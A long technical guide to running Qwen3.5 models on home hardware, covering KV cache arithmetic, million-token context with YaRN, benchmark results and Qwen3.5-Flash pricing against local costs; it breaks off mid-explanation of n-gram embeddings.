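Long reasoning is more of a nuisance on a local machine than on a fast server. On a Spark, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take the 27B about 11 minutes at 15 tokens per second, the 122B-A10B about 7 minutes at 24 tokens per second, and the 35B-A3B a little over 2 minutes at 72 tokens per second. The choice of agent program can also double the wait on a local machine. Raschka, in *Local Open-Weight LLMs in Coding Harnesses*, found that Claude Code seemed to use twice as many tokens as OpenAI's Codex.

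Users can switch thinking off, but Artificial Analysis measured lower accuracy without it. The models sometimes repeat themselves. To reduce this, Unsloth's Qwen3.5 guide recommends a presence penalty, which discourages tokens already in the text, but warns that a high value may slightly lower quality.

### Choosing the software

For one person on an ordinary computer, llama.cpp is usually the best choice. It runs on NVIDIA, AMD and Apple hardware, or on a processor alone, and can split a model between the graphics card and main memory. Ollama is easier to install, but Unsloth warned in March that Unsloth's Qwen3.5 files did not work in Ollama because they keep the vision encoder separate. The GX10's owner did run the 35B-A3B in Ollama at about 30 tokens per second, but reached 72 only after compiling llama.cpp from source.

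Mac owners can also use programs built on MLX, such as oMLX. Serving several requests at once makes better use of the hardware. On the M3 Ultra, eight simultaneous requests to the 35B-A3B produced 279 tokens per second in total, about three times the rate of a single request.

vLLM and SGLang are designed for this kind of shared use, mostly on NVIDIA cards, and suit a team or a program that runs many agents. According to Marie, llama.cpp is very slow under such loads. Qwen also recommends KTransformers, which divides the work between processor and graphics card. Support in vLLM and SGLang was still new at the launch, and Qwen told users to install development versions of both.

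### Choosing the model

The best direct comparison of the 27B and the 35B-A3B on home hardware comes from García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*. They used llama.cpp to run 4-bit versions of both models on one RTX 4090, a consumer card with 24 GB of memory. Each model tried 15 tasks five times. The tasks involved public transport and city data, such as cleaning a timetable or linking museums to their nearest stops, and a program checked the resulting files.

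| | 27B | 35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts passed, with tools | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| Tasks passed on all five attempts | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Median time per attempt | 79 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Attempts passed in a single reply, without tools | 62.7% | 42.7% |

Without tools, the 27B led the 35B-A3B by 20 points. With tools, the models could inspect the data, run their programs and correct mistakes, and the remaining difference in pass rates was too small for García-Carrasco and colleagues to rank them. The 35B-A3B needed less than a third of the 27B's time, so it could often make two attempts before the 27B finished one.

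On a graphics card with 24 or 32 GB, the 35B-A3B is the better choice for agents that can check their own work, and the 27B is better for answers that have to be right the first time. On a 32 GB Mac with a base M5 chip, the 27B could generate at most 10 tokens per second, so only the 35B-A3B would run at a comfortable speed.

On a machine with 128 GB of shared memory, the 122B-A10B makes more sense than the 27B. Artificial Analysis gave the two the same overall score at launch, but the 122B-A10B generates text faster there and scored higher on factual questions about pictures in Alibaba's tables. Compressing it to fit much less memory is harder to justify. *CompressionBench* (2026) tests versions cut to 48 and 32 GiB, but it accepts any that keep 80% of the original's accuracy, a standard well short of near-lossless. A buyer with that little memory would probably get more from the 27B or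 the 35B-A3B at 4 bits or above.

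## A million tokens on a 32 GB graphics card

Alibaba's claim is correct about memory. With the weights and the KV cache both at 4 bits, the 35B-A3B and a million-token text take up about 28 GB. But an RTX 5090 would probably need 15 minutes or more to process that text before it began to answer. The model can find most single facts in a text of this length, but it is worse at reasoning. It wrongly answers four in ten questions about sets of documents only a tenth as long.

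### The size of the KV cache

The cache holds keys and values for every token in every full-attention layer. The space it needs per token is:

**full-attention layers × 2 × KV heads × head size × bytes per number**

The factor of 2 is there because each key comes with a value. A KV head is one set of keys and values that several query heads share, and the head size is how many numbers each key or value contains. The 35B-A3B has 10 full-attention layers, 2 KV heads and a head size of 256, according to its model card and Qwen's configuration file. That makes 10,240 numbers per token, or 20,480 bytes at 16 bits each.

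The longest window Qwen supports is 1,010,000 tokens. The table gives the cache for a text of that length.

| | 35B-A3B | 27B | 122B-A10B | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-attention layers | 10 | 16 | 12 | 94 |
| KV heads | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Head size | 256 | 256 | 256 | 128 |
| Bytes per token at 16 bits | 20,480 | 65,536 | 24,576 | 192,512 |
| Cache at 16 bits | 20.7 GB | 66.2 GB | 24.8 GB | 194.4 GB |
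| Cache at 8 bits | 10.3 GB | 33.1 GB | 12.4 GB | 97.2 GB |
| Cache at 4 bits | 5.2 GB | 16.5 GB | 6.2 GB | 48.6 GB |

The older Qwen3-235B-A22B needs more than nine times as much cache as the 35B-A3B, mainly because all its layers keep a cache, while only a quarter of the 35B-A3B's do. Even at 4 bits, its cache alone would not fit on a 32 GB card. The 27B has fewer parameters than the 35B-A3B but needs 3.2 times as much cache because it has more full-attention layers and twice as many KV heads.

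Measurements agree with this arithmetic. Hardware Corner, a website about computers for running AI models, loaded 4-bit versions of both models in llama.cpp and measured their memory use. Increasing the context from 4,000 to 262,000 tokens added 17 GB for the 27B, compared with 16.9 GB by the formula, and about 6 GB for the 35B-A3B, compared with 5.3 GB.

### Adding the weights

A "4-bit" cache usually takes about 4.5 bits per number because it also stores scales, as compressed weights do. The next table uses 4.5 bits for the cache and Unsloth's memory figures for the 4-bit weights.

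| | 35B-A3B | 27B | 27B | 122B-A10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,010,000 | 1,010,000 | 800,000 | 1,010,000 |
| Weights | 22 GB | 17 GB | 17 GB | 70 GB |
| KV cache | 5.8 GB | 18.6 GB | 14.7 GB | 7.0 GB |
| Total | 27.8 GB | 35.6 GB | 31.7 GB | 77.0 GB |
| Card | 32 GB | 32 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB |

The 35B-A3B leaves about 4 GB free for the operating system, temporary results and, for image input, a vision encoder of just under 1 GB. The Gated DeltaNet layers' fixed-size memories take well under 0.1 GB. A million tokens therefore fit, with a little memory to spare.

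The same calculation explains why Alibaba's figure for the 27B is lower. VentureBeat reported "over 800K tokens" for that model without naming a card, and 800,000 tokens almost exactly fill 32 GB. A card sold as 32 GB holds about 34 billion bytes, which leaves some working room. The 122B-A10B fits on an 80 GB card, but only with one of the smaller 4-bit files.

A 16-bit cache for a million tokens would not fit beside the 35B-A3B's weights, and the limit would be somewhere above 400,000 tokens. An 8-bit cache might just fit. It takes about 11 GB with its scales, and Hardware Corner's 4-bit file used 19 GB in total with a short text, which makes about 30 GB together. The 8-bit cache is worth trying before a 4-bit one.

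Users have come fairly close to these limits with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's successor. *Running Qwen 35B MoE at 450k Context on a Single 32GB GPU* describes a set-up with room for 450,000 tokens on an RTX 5090. Its author wanted accurate code, so chose 6-bit weights, which take 28.5 GB, and compressed the cache to 3 bits to fit in the remaining 2.7 GB. Using 4-bit weights would have left room for far more text.

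In *Qwen 3.6 35B on RTX 5060 Ti*, njannasch ran the successor model with its full native window of 262,144 tokens on a mid-range RTX 5060 Ti with 16 GB, using 3-bit weights and a 4-bit cache. The same user had managed only 163,000 tokens with the Qwen3.5 version.

### What a compressed cache loses

Rounding a key causes a small error in how well it matches a query. In a short text, the right key usually still matches best. A long text contains many more keys that nearly match, so the error is more likely to make a wrong key match best. A compressed cache can therefore do well on short tests and badly on long ones.

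An 8-bit cache reduces quality very little. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model with the same 48 Gated DeltaNet and 16 full-attention layers as Qwen3.5-27B. Switching to an 8-bit cache changed task scores no more than repeating the test did. Perplexity on texts of 32,000 tokens rose by 0.13 with 16-bit weights and by 0.41 with 4-bit weights. Choosing the cache's scales from sample text instead of leaving them at 1 removed most of the larger rise.

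The evidence for 4 bits is encouraging too. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compared 4-bit and 8-bit caches for a compressed model that, like Qwen3.5, keeps full attention in only some layers. Across 35 benchmarks, the model kept a median of 99.36% of its original accuracy with the 4-bit cache and 99.52% with the 8-bit one. The developers still made 8 bits the default because the software ran the 8-bit cache faster and supported it better. A median can also hide a large loss on the few benchmarks that use very long texts.

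The method of compression matters as well. *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026) asked three models to retrieve several facts from one text:

| Nominally 4-bit method | Actual bits per number | 3B model | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIVI | 5.0 | 89.0 | 100 | 98.5 |
| The paper's own method | 4.1 | 80.4 | 98.1 | 94.9 |

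At 5 bits, the 35B-A3B's cache for a million tokens would take 6.5 GB, so even the larger format fits.

The damage can grow with length, as tests at 2 bits show. *WUSH-KV* (2026) measured retrieval by the older Qwen3-8B with a 2-bit cache, and accuracy fell from 97.4% at 4,000 tokens to 57.3% at 128,000. The model itself accounts for some of that drop, because 128,000 tokens is four times its native window. But the quantization method also matters. *D-Quant* (2026) tested different methods of about 2 bits on the same model at 128,000 tokens. Its own method scored 70.9, and the best of the others scored 57.1.

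"Near-lossless" fairly describes a good 4-bit cache on texts of ordinary length. Extending that description to a million tokens is an extrapolation, and the 2-bit results are a reason for caution.

### How long the card takes to read

Before it can answer, the model has to process the whole prompt. Hardware Corner measured how fast an RTX 5090 does this with a 4-bit version of the 35B-A3B:

| Length of text | Reading, tokens/s | Writing, tokens/s |
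|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 6,605 | 165 |
| 32,000 | 5,611 | 143 |
| 65,000 | 4,624 | 134 |
| 131,000 | 3,242 | 118 |
| 262,000 | 2,003 | 97 |
| 1,000,000 (estimate) | 650 | 45 to 50 |

The estimate in the last row is extrapolated from the time per token. Reading one token takes 0.15 milliseconds at 4,000 tokens and 0.50 at 262,000. The increase is close to linear, as expected, because the full-attention layers compare each new token with every token before it. Extending the line gives about 1.6 milliseconds per token at a million.

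The wait for a million tokens is about 26 minutes if each measured speed is the average for the whole text, which is how Hardware Corner treats it. If each is instead the speed reached at that point in the text, the earlier tokens went faster and the wait is about 14 minutes.

A separate run on an older RTX 3090 supports the shorter estimate. With part of the model in main memory, that card read 260,000 tokens at an average of 1,045 per second. If the 3090's benchmark speeds were averages, the same extrapolation would predict only about 850 per second, even with the whole model on the card. But unpacking a 4-bit cache takes extra work, so reading the prompt will probably take at least 14 minutes.

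The 27B is slower. By the same method, an RTX 5090 running it would take 30 to 60 minutes to read 800,000 tokens.

Machines with plenty of shared memory have room for a long context but read it slowly. AMD's Strix Halo, a processor for small desktops and laptops, can have 64 GB or more, enough for a million tokens without a compressed cache. But Hardware Corner measured a reading speed of only 250 tokens per second at 131,000 tokens with an 8-bit version of the 35B-A3B. Reading slows further as the context grows, so a million tokens would take more than three hours.

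A wait of 15 or 25 minutes may be acceptable for a job that runs overnight. A program that keeps the cache in memory can then answer a second question about the same text without the same wait, because it doesn't have to reread the text. But the wait is much too long for a conversation about documents that change all the time.

### How YaRN stretches the window

For texts longer than the native window of 262,144 tokens, Qwen recommends YaRN, which changes the signals that mark each token's position.

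Those signals are rotations of 64 numbers in each query and key, grouped into 32 pairs that each turn at their own speed as the text goes on. The fastest pair completes a circle about every six tokens, while the slowest would need around 38 million. The fast pairs help the model distinguish neighbouring words, and the slow ones help it estimate roughly how far apart two passages are.

The slow pairs cause problems past the native window. A pair that turns a quarter of a circle over 262,144 tokens completes the circle at four times that length, passing through angles that never occurred at the native length. Fast pairs don't have this problem because they went through every angle thousands of times within the native window.

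YaRN slows down the slow pairs. With a factor of 4, the pair in this example again turns only a quarter of a circle, now over 1,048,576 tokens. The fast pairs keep their speed, since slowing them would blur the order of neighbouring words. At the method's usual thresholds, 15 of Qwen3.5's 32 pairs are unchanged, 10 turn at a quarter of their old speed, and the 7 in between slow down by smaller amounts. YaRN also enlarges the rotated numbers slightly, which concentrates attention more on the best matches.

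Most software applies the same factor to every text, even short ones. Two passages 4,000 tokens apart then produce the slow-pair angles that corresponded to a distance of 1,000 in training, so Qwen warns that YaRN may hurt results on shorter texts. It advises users to turn YaRN on only for long texts, and to choose a factor of 2 if they typically need 524,288 tokens.

*Jet-Long* (2026) measured this trade-off on an older model, Qwen3-4B-Base. On the shortest texts, YaRN raised perplexity slightly, from 9.74 to 10.12. On the longest, where the model broke down without YaRN, it lowered perplexity from 104.66 to 12.98. The paper's own method, which adapts to the length of the text, did better than YaRN on both, with perplexities of 9.74 and 9.62.

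Qwen3.5 may degrade less on short texts, because it rotates only a quarter of the numbers in each query and key, and only in a quarter of its layers. Qwen3-Next, which introduced this design, scored 98.5 on RULER at 4,000 tokens with YaRN, the same as the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, which used a different method.

### Finding facts in very long texts

RULER hides facts in filler text and asks the model to find them, follow chains of references or count words. Several organisations have published scores for Qwen models and their rivals:

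| Model | Tester | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 | 512,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | NVIDIA | – | 96.7 | 96.0 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen | 93.9 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct | Qwen | 96.0 | 93.5 | 86.9 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B base | TuringLLM | 88.9 | 81.8 | – | – |
| Turing-20B-A2B | TuringLLM | 84.9 | 81.3 | 77.4 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | NVIDIA | – | 52.3 | 46.7 | 22.3 |

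The 122B-A10B does very well at a million tokens, scoring almost the same as NVIDIA's own competing model, which scored 91.6. NVIDIA gave each model 100 samples per task. This is good evidence that the Qwen3.5 design can retrieve facts far beyond its native window.

Smaller models' scores fall more as the context grows. *TuringLLM* (2026) tested three small Qwen3.5 base models within their native window. All three scored above 92 at 8,000 tokens, but at 256,000 the 9B scored 81.8, the 4B 72.6 and the 2B 65.1. Base models have not had the later training that might help with such tasks. The paper's own model, Turing-20B-A2B, lost 7.5 points when stretched with YaRN from 128,000 to 512,000 tokens. Qwen's scores for Qwen3-Next, which has the same 3 billion active parameters as the 35B-A3B, fell by 13.2 points between 256,000 tokens and a million.

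The best evidence for the 35B-A3B itself at a million tokens comes from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. They ran only RULER's needle-in-a-haystack tasks, which ask for facts stated outright in the text. The 35B-A3B scored 94.3 over 400 samples with thinking off.

The full RULER test is harder than its needle tasks alone. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super scored 98.3 on the needle tasks and 91.6 on the full test. If the same gap applied to the 35B-A3B, its full score would be in the high 80s.

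A model with a high average score can also fail almost completely on some tasks. *Jet-Long* reports separate scores on the 13 RULER tasks for Qwen3-8B-Base, extended with YaRN to 65,536 tokens. They range from 7.2 to 100.

Qwen ran a similar search test on video with an earlier model, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B. Qwen, as quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), reports that the model always found a particular frame in videos of up to 256,000 tokens, or 30 minutes. With YaRN, it found the frame 99.5% of the time at a million tokens, or about two hours. However, a single striking frame is easy to find, and this model had full attention in every layer.

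### Reasoning over what the model has read

Most people who load a large collection of documents want more than a search function. Alibaba reports two tests of reasoning over long texts:

| Test | 35B-A3B | 27B | 122B-A10B | Length of the texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR | 58.5 | 66.1 | 66.9 | About 100,000 tokens on average |
| LongBench v2 | 59.0 | 60.6 | 60.2 | 8,000 to 2 million words |

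AA-LCR has 100 questions about real company reports, legal documents and academic papers. The model has to combine several sources to answer each one. The 35B-A3B gets about four in ten wrong, even though each document set takes up just over a tenth of the window.

LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions, and some of its texts are much longer. The longest exceed even the extended window, so testers have to shorten them. Alibaba gives only an overall score, so readers can't tell whether the models do worse on the longest texts.

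Yang and colleagues also ran CL-Bench, in which a model must learn unfamiliar material from the text it is given and then apply it. The 35B-A3B scored 15.5, far below its 94.3 on the needle tasks. Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 12.2, so small models generally have this weakness, not just Qwen.

Based on these results, a million-token window is most useful for finding particular passages in a large collection and much less useful for drawing conclusions from all of it. The user who set up 450,000 tokens on an RTX 5090 similarly recommended the native window for critical work and the longer one for exploratory searches and broad summaries.

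The launch claim also depends on using YaRN, 4-bit weights and a compressed cache together to handle a million tokens on a 32 GB card. Testers have mostly examined these separately. Neither NVIDIA nor Yang and colleagues mention compressing the cache in their million-token tests, so their scores are probably the best a home user could expect.

The native window of 262,144 tokens is a much safer choice on the same card and doesn't require YaRN. At that length, the 35B-A3B's 16-bit cache takes 5.4 GB, which brings the total with 4-bit weights to about 27 GB, so the cache doesn't need compression. An RTX 5090 reads a full window in about two minutes or less. Someone who regularly needs a longer context may do better with the newer Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released with a million-token window on 4 December, according to TechNode.

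## Qwen3.5-Flash, the hosted version

Qwen3.5-Flash is Alibaba's hosted counterpart of the 35B-A3B, and it is so cheap that few people would save money by running the open model at home. Flash costs $0.40 per million output tokens outside China, while a home graphics card can use about $0.25 of electricity to generate the same number. Running the model locally saves money mainly on jobs that have far more input than output, or that keep the card busy with several requests at once. For most other users, the reason to run it locally is privacy or control.

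### What Flash adds to the open model

Zhang and Xing reported that Alibaba built Flash on the 35B-A3B, but outsiders cannot download Flash to check whether the two have identical weights. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* (2026), Alibaba does not disclose the parameter counts of its commercial models.

The Apache licence covers the 35B-A3B but not Flash, contrary to The Decoder's report. Epoch AI correctly lists Flash's weights as closed. A company that builds a product on Flash could still switch to a downloaded copy of the 35B-A3B and would probably get similar answers.

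Flash has a million-token window. Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.5-flash* lists its thinking-mode limits as 983,616 tokens of input, 81,920 of reasoning and 65,536 of output. The larger window probably does not fix the open model's weakness at reasoning over long texts.

Qwen Cloud's *Qwen3.5-Flash* lists five built-in tools: web search, a web page reader, a code interpreter, image search by text, and image search by image. Web search is probably the most useful, because the model has little factual knowledge and often guesses. At launch, web search cost $10 per 1,000 searches, according to VentureBeat, while the code interpreter was free for a limited time. At that price, one search costs as much as 25,000 output tokens, so an agent that searches often may spend more on searches than on text.

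Alibaba's platform provides these tools for more than just Flash. Alibaba Cloud's *Models* (2026) also lists built-in tools for the hosted 35B-A3B. Someone running the model at home can connect similar tools but has to set them up and maintain them.

### Prices at the launch

Prices in the table are per million tokens. The Claude price comes from VentureBeat, and the GPT-5-mini price is OpenAI's price at launch.

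| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Flash, Beijing, requests up to 128,000 tokens | $0.029 | $0.287 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash, Singapore | $0.10 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5-mini | $0.25 | $2.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $3.00 | $15.00 |

Sonnet cost 37.5 times as much as Flash per output token in Singapore. The difference in the final bill is smaller because the Qwen model generates much more output. When Artificial Analysis ran its index, the 35B-A3B generated about 100 million output tokens and Sonnet generated 25 million. At these prices, the output would cost $40 from Flash and $375 from Sonnet, about nine times as much.

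The lower price in China applies only to fairly short requests. Alibaba Cloud sets the Beijing price by the length of the input, and charges every token in the request at the same rate:

| Input in one request | Beijing, input / output | Singapore, input / output |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 128,000 tokens | $0.029 / $0.287 | $0.10 / $0.40 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | $0.115 / $1.147 | $0.10 / $0.40 |
| 256,000 to 1 million | $0.172 / $1.72 | $0.10 / $0.40 |

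A 900,000-token prompt costs about 15 cents in Beijing and 9 cents in Singapore. Caching makes repeated questions about the same text much cheaper. In Singapore, storing a prompt in the cache costs $0.125 per million tokens and reading it back costs $0.01. Twenty questions about the 900,000-token text would cost $1.80 in input without the cache and about $0.28 with it, if the cache does not expire between questions.

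### Current price and status

Flash is still on sale at its launch prices. Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing*, a list recent enough to include Qwen4-Max, gives the same yuan prices for Beijing, and the Singapore price still works out to $0.10 and $0.40. New customers no longer get the million free tokens that Alibaba offered outside mainland China in April. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to companies hosting models, has sold Flash below Alibaba's list price, at $0.065 and $0.26.

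Alibaba has since released three newer Flash models. These are their Beijing prices in yuan per million tokens, with input first:

| Model | 20,000-token request | 100,000-token request | 900,000-token request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.2 / 2 | 0.2 / 2 | 1.2 / 12 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 1.2 / 7.2 | 1.2 / 7.2 | 4.8 / 28.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.6 / 2.4 | 1.2 / 4.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.8 / 2.7 | 0.8 / 2.7 | 0.8 / 2.7 |

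Alibaba Cloud promises much better results from Qwen3.6-Flash, particularly for programming agents, but its input price for short requests is six times that of Qwen3.5-Flash. Prices fell again with later versions. Qwen3.7-Flash now costs less than Qwen3.5-Flash for short requests, and Qwen3.8-Flash costs less for very long ones. Qwen3.5-Flash is still the cheapest of the four for requests of around 100,000 tokens.

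### Why the open model costs more on Alibaba's cloud

Alibaba also hosts the 35B-A3B under its own name and charges more for it than for Flash. Artificial Analysis lists it at $0.25 for input and $2.00 for output, the same as GPT-5-mini at launch. It calls this expensive for an open model of that size, since the median is $0.13 and $0.30. The gap between the open model and Flash is narrower in Beijing, where short requests cost 0.4 and 3.2 yuan on the open model and 0.2 and 2 yuan on Flash.

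The hosted 35B-A3B costs more than Flash but offers less. According to Alibaba Cloud, it has a context window of 262,144 tokens and no caching or batch discount. In Singapore, customers can send it 600 requests per minute, compared with 15,000 for Flash.

Alibaba has not explained the price, but volume is a plausible reason. A server that handles many requests together reads the weights once for all of them, so a popular model costs less to run per token. The low request limit on the open version suggests that Alibaba sets aside little capacity for it. Alibaba may also want customers to choose Flash, which no competitor can host. Five companies offer the 35B-A3B, according to Artificial Analysis, so a customer who wants that exact model can compare providers.

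### The cost of a million tokens at home

Suppose a graphics card writes 100 tokens per second and draws 450 watts. A million tokens then take 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours, and use 1.25 kilowatt-hours. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $0.25. The same calculation works for any machine:

**kilowatt-hours per million tokens = watts ÷ (3.6 × tokens per second)**

The card usually costs more than the electricity. NVIDIA launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999, and shops have often charged more. The next table spreads $2,000 over three years and leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer.

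| Use per day | Tokens written in three years | Card, per million | Electricity, per million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 394 million | $5.07 | $0.25 | $5.32 |
| 8 hours | 3.2 billion | $0.63 | $0.25 | $0.88 |
| 24 hours | 9.5 billion | $0.21 | $0.25 | $0.46 |

Even running a card around the clock costs slightly more per token than using Flash at $0.40 per million output tokens. The difference is much larger for light use. Someone who needs a million output tokens a month would pay Alibaba $4.80 a year, while the card would lose about $667 of its value over the same period.

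For people who already own a suitable card for games or other work, electricity is the only extra cost. They save 15 cents per million tokens in this example, but would save nothing if electricity cost more than $0.32 per kilowatt-hour, as it does for most German households. A more efficient machine, such as a Mac generating 60 tokens per second on 50 watts, would use about 5 cents of electricity per million tokens.

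Buying a card makes more sense when the alternative is Alibaba's hosted 35B-A3B, at $2.00. The card pays for itself after about 1.1 billion tokens, or nearly three hours of text generation a day for three years. It would pay for itself sooner if the alternative were Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the 35B-A3B is clearly worse at fixing software and operating a computer, so it cannot replace Sonnet for many customers.

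Users have measured up to 214 tokens per second on an RTX 5090, which at the same power would roughly halve the cost per token of both the electricity and the card. Serving several requests at once also helps. On one Mac, eight simultaneous requests tripled total output. If the card in the example gained as much without drawing more power, it would generate 300 tokens per second and use 8 cents of electricity per million tokens. It would then be cheaper than Flash if it ran for more than about five and a half hours a day.

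Local use makes the most sense for jobs with long inputs and short outputs, because a graphics card processes input much faster than it generates output. For example, a company might want 500-token summaries of 32,000-token documents, with thinking turned off. At that length, an RTX 5090 processes about 5,600 input tokens per second and generates 100 output tokens per second, so each document takes about 6 seconds to process and 5 seconds to summarise.

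| For each document | Local card | Flash, Singapore | Flash, Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | $0.0003 (electricity) | $0.0034 | $0.0011 |
| Documents needed to pay for the card | – | 640,000 | 2.5 million |
| Work per day over three years | – | 1.7 hours | 6.8 hours |

An insurer or a large archive might have that many documents. A household does not, and neither do most small firms.

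### Speed and upkeep

Flash's main advantage over a home computer is capacity rather than speed. A customer in Singapore can send it up to 5 million tokens a minute, so it can process a thousand documents at the same time. OpenRouter lists its speed at about 90 tokens per second, which is slower than an RTX 5090 and only somewhat faster than an ordinary Mac with an M5 chip.

Users of the hosted version also avoid maintenance, such as the fixes that early local users needed for tool calls. Alibaba does this work and pays for the hardware.

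### Where the text goes

Alibaba Cloud lets customers choose where it stores and processes the text they send to Flash, and in April 2026 the choice affected the price:

| Option | Storage | Processing | Price for short requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese mainland | Beijing | Chinese mainland | $0.029 / $0.287 |
| Global | Virginia or Frankfurt | Anywhere in the world | $0.029 / $0.287 |
| International | Singapore | Anywhere except the Chinese mainland | $0.10 / $0.40 |
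| EU | Frankfurt | European Union | $0.10 / $0.40 |
| Hong Kong | Hong Kong | Hong Kong | $0.10 / $0.40 |

Customers outside China can therefore get the Chinese price through the Global option, but only if they accept that Alibaba may process their text in any country, including mainland China, which the International option excludes. Keeping the text within the European Union may satisfy a rule about where data must stay, but input then costs 3.4 times as much. It also does not help an organisation that cannot share its documents with any other company.

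### Changes and withdrawals

Alibaba can also change the model behind the name. It says it updates its commercial models periodically, and advises customers who need a fixed version to use a dated snapshot. The 23 February snapshot of Flash costs the same as the ordinary version but lacks caching, and in Singapore it accepts only 60 requests per minute. Alibaba typically keeps a snapshot for one month after releasing the next.

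Two months after the launch, Alibaba Cloud was recommending Qwen3.6-Flash instead in most regions. In its *Model decommissioning policy*, the company promises at least three months' notice before it shuts down a stable model. Requests to that model fail after the shutdown. Alibaba Cloud retired one batch of models on 10 October 2026 and has scheduled another for 19 January 2027, so anyone who depends on Flash should check the announcements.

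CloudBase, Tencent's platform for building apps, removed Flash on 8 September 2026. Its *Notice on the Offline of Qwen3.5 Series Models* told developers to change their code before that date. CloudBase would automatically switch anyone who had not done so to a different model, Hy3, and charge them Hy3's price.

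## Models of the same size from Qwen3 to Qwen4

Alibaba's newest small models are much better than its older ones of similar size. On version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 30. On version 5.0.2, Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 25 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 20. The versions use different tests, so the two gains cannot be added. Qwen4-35B-A3B has about 57 billion parameters in total, more than its name suggests.

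### The two series

| Date | About 3 billion active parameters | Dense, 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | – |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | – |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-27B |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-27B |
| August 2026 | – | Qwen3.8-27B |
| December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | – |

Between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, Alibaba changed the architecture, data and reinforcement learning together, and the models' scores on three visual reasoning tests rose by 18 to 21 points.

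The step to Qwen3.6 changed much less. *Architectural Comparison*, by a Hugging Face user, found that the two 35B-A3B models both have 40 layers, with the same vector length, vocabulary and pattern of Gated DeltaNet and full attention. Any difference in ability must therefore come almost entirely from training. Qwen (2026) describes the aims as stability and practical usefulness, based on user feedback. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* lists one new ability, keeping earlier reasoning available later in a conversation. The context window is still 262,144 tokens, with YaRN for anything longer. Neither of the two index comparisons includes a Qwen3.6 model, so they don't measure the effect of this training.

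### Qwen3.8-27B

*Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) notes that the model, which came out in August, tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Qwen3.8-27B was one point behind two much larger open models, GLM-5.2 with 753 billion parameters and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.7 trillion.

Its lead over Qwen3.5-35B-A3B needs adjusting because a dense 27B model does nine times as much arithmetic per token. Qwen3.5-27B scored five points higher than Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on version 4.0 of the index. If the gap was similar on version 4.1.1, Qwen3.5-27B would have scored about 35, and the gain at 27 billion parameters would be about 17 points instead of 22.

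Some of the gain also depends on longer reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B* gives scores at several settings:

| Thinking setting | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra high | 52 | – |
| Medium | 44 | – |
| Low | 43 | – |
| On (no levels) | – | 30 |
| Off | 35 | 24 |

With thinking off, the newer model leads by 11 points, half its lead with thinking on. Its score without thinking also beats the older model's score with thinking. A large part of the improvement therefore does not depend on long reasoning, but the full score of 52 does. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, the model wrote 160 million tokens to complete the index, while the median for comparable models was 43 million. On home hardware, writing that many more tokens would mean long waits, and the model is already slow on most machines.

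### Sparse attention and a native million-token window

Qwen3.8-27B kept Qwen3.5's mix of Gated DeltaNet and full attention. Qwen4-35B-A3B keeps Gated DeltaNet but replaces full attention with sparse attention, which compares each new token with a selection of earlier tokens instead of all of them. If a layer selected 2,000 tokens from a million, it would make 500 times fewer comparisons, though selecting the tokens also takes some computation. The selection may leave out a relevant token.

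This change addresses a weakness of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which read long texts slowly on a home graphics card mainly because it used full attention. TechNode also reports that the new combination needs less memory for long texts.

Qwen4-35B-A3B has a native context window of 1,048,576 tokens, four times that of Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. Faisal (2026) notes in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B* that Alibaba built this length into the model instead of extending the window after training. Users therefore no longer need YaRN, which may reduce performance on short texts, to reach a million tokens.

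A particular set-up may not be able to use a model's full native context window. PyTorchKR's *Qwen4-35B-A3B 공개* (2026) describes a 4-bit version running in SGLang on a 32 GB RTX 5090 with the KV cache limited to 32,768 tokens.

### N-gram embeddings

An n-gram is a run of n tokens, such as a pair or triple. Every language model has a table with a vector for each token. N-gram embeddings add a second table for short runs of tokens, so the model can look up learned information about a phrase instead of working it out from the separate words.

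Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B*, uses the phrase "New York City" to explain the process. When the model reaches "City", it looks up both the pair "York City" and the group of three "New York City". The steps are:

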